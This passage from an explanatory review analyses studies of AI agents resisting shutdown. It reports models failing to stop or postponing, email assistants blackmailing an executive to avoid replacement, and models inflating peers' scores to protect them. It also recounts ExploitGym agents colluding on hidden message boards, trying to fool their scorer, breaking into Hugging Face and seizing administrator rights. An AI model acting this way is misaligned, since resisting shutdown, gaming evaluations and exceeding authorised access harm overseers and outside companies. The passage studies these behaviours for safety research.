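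Fable 5 always stopped when a signature let it check who was asking, but failed to stop 23% of the time when it couldn't check. It also ignored all but one of the false requests. Much of what looks like resistance in tests without signatures may therefore be sensible caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stops when asked, but anyone who can plant a message in its files can usually stop it too.

On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain all of them. In one such case, Kimi K3 asked for a delay because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Some failures also involved misreading. When told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, Kimi wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. On SWE-chat, 18.5% of the failures came from models that agreed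 to stop but chose the action for postponing.

One of the six requests told the model that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use its changes. This request produced the fewest failures in all three sets of recordings. You would expect this if models carry on in order to finish the task, because a cancelled task no longer needs finishing. A system that valued staying on for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist as before. But cancelling the task also withdraws the order to do it, so the result doesn't show whether the models were pursuing an outcome or following orders.

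Other AI models, acting as judges, found the SWE-chat tests harder to recognise as tests than the benchmark ones. If the tested models resisted less when they recognised a test, SWE-chat should have the highest rate of resistance, but its rate lies between the other two. The three sets also differ in their tasks and in the software around the model, so this is weak evidence either way.

The results don't support the simple link between ability and resistance that someone might expect from Turner and Tadepalli's argument. Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model, fails to stop more often than the other models on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 hardly ever fail when they can check the signature. Developers may have trained the stronger models more heavily to stop when asked. If so, retargetability helps developers, because they can also train a system to stop.

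### Blackmail in a fictional company

The scenario from the emotion experiments, in which an email assistant can blackmail an executive over his affair to stop him replacing it, comes from a 2025 study by Anthropic. It tests something closer to power over people, since the model has to change the executive's mind. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Those models are now old, and the early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the emotion experiments did so far less often. Another scenario, set in a server room, involved actions that could lead to someone's death, and the researchers called it "extremely contrived".

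*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's report as study material. In it, Anthropic attributes the harmful behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and rules out confusion or error. Misread instructions are a poorer explanation here than in the maths experiment, where a model had to ask for the next problem to obey the shutdown, which could be confusing. It is obvious without clarification that an email assistant shouldn't blackmail people, and explicit instructions against such behaviour didn't eliminate it.

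Imitation is a much stronger rival explanation. In a novel, a character who learned of both the replacement and the affair would almost certainly use the affair to try to stop the replacement, and language models learn from many novels. To test how much this matters, researchers could hide the affair among dozens of other facts, or give the model a less dramatic way to achieve the same thing, such as quietly moving the date of its replacement. If the model still protected its task, imitation would explain less of its behavior.

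Some models also used blackmail when they faced replacement but had no conflict with the company over goals. In these cases, it is harder to identify a task that the blackmail served. The model may have been acting to keep doing its job, to survive for its own sake, or to follow the story set up by the scenario, and the blackmail would look the same in each case. In DeepMind's experiment, a model facing a similar threat did not resist, but it had been clearly instructed to allow its replacement.

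Imitation may also help explain why some models protect other models from shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang) describes models doing this, for example by giving other models inflated scores, often when nobody has given them an incentive. This doesn't obviously help a model with its own task, but people protect their colleagues and often write about it.

*The Law of Stop* points out that such studies use stylised dilemmas, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how often comparable behaviour happens in real use. In 2025, Anthropic said it knew of no real-world cases of this kind of misalignment.

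### What a model says about its reasons

Many of these studies quote what models wrote while deciding what to do. A model that writes "I must finish the task" might be reasoning instrumentally, trying to follow an order or continuing a story about a determined worker. Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to classify the stated reasons, and they warn that the labels don't establish the underlying motive. On SWE-bench, 52.1% of the responses that failed to comply gave no reason.

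A model's statements about its feelings are even less help. It can write a convincing plea for its life without being afraid, because it learned from human text. Developers can also train it to deny having feelings, whether or not it has any. Neither statement changes the prediction. If clearer instructions remove the resistance, they do so whether the model's writing sounded calm or terrified.

A model's stated reasons are useful when they suggest what to change next. The DeepMind team read Gemini's reasoning, saw that it kept returning to the unfinished maths, and guessed that the model couldn't tell which instruction took priority. When the team made the priority clear, the resistance stopped. Their conclusion rests mainly on this change in behaviour, because the reasoning alone would have been much weaker evidence.

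### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained unauthorised access to its servers.

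The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they say were often unreliable.

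Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks, which the test's designers hadn't intended. These agents could pass only by fooling the program that scored them. The agents soon had a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had got them, a check OpenAI hadn't set up. They tried to get records of other runs to learn how the scorer worked, and thought Hugging Face might have some. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers.

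This is means-directed behaviour on a large scale. Hugging Face had nothing the agents sought for its own sake, and an agent that already knew how the scorer worked would have had little reason to go there. Interest in the attack also dropped sharply after it turned up nothing useful about the scorer. This suggests that access was only a means, but the drop may also be explained by a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopping at about the same time, for reasons METR couldn't establish.

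Misread instructions explain less here than in the maths experiment, because the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They also knew they were in a test, and their whole plan depended on it. But Hugging Face is a real company, and a system that treats everything as part of a test can still harm people outside it.

Imitation is harder to rule out. Of 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, partly from what METR calls a general inclination to help their peers. They gave one another assignments and pressured reluctant volunteers. One agent reacted to the discovery of the board with "OH MY GOD!" People behave this way in groups and write about it this way. But the agents could easily have been both imitating people and reasoning instrumentally, since copying how people cooperate is an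 effective way to get something done.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, because the results might help the others. A drive to survive would not easily explain this, since an agent that valued continuing to run for its own sake should have refused. The agents that organised the experiments looked for volunteers with little budget left, and they told one agent that it would give up nothing by helping because its score was already lost.

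The incident also doesn't show that training gave the agents the final goal of getting passing scores. In Turner's essay, the test is whether a system would choose reward over finishing its task if it could have only one. An agent given an impossible task couldn't finish it, so it never had that choice.

The agents gained power in the broad sense. They built shared tools, improved their access to the internet and obtained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems, all of which would help with many goals besides passing a test. As far as METR could tell, they sought these to pass the test. Nothing in its findings suggests that they sought control over people, or that they would have kept collecting access after finding a way to pass.

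However, the investigation wasn't designed to settle that. Its agreed scope excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded two things that OpenAI disclosed itself. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Also, asking a very persistent model to hack in a test is a poor guide to how often an ordinary assistant would do the same.

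On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot". A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do so. Omohundro described much the same mechanism in 2008, and it requires no motive beyond completing the task. Researchers could test this explanation directly by running the same agents again in an isolated copy of the environment and telling them at the start exactly how the scorer works. If the agents wanted access only to learn how the scorer works, they should then leave the copy of Hugging Face alone.
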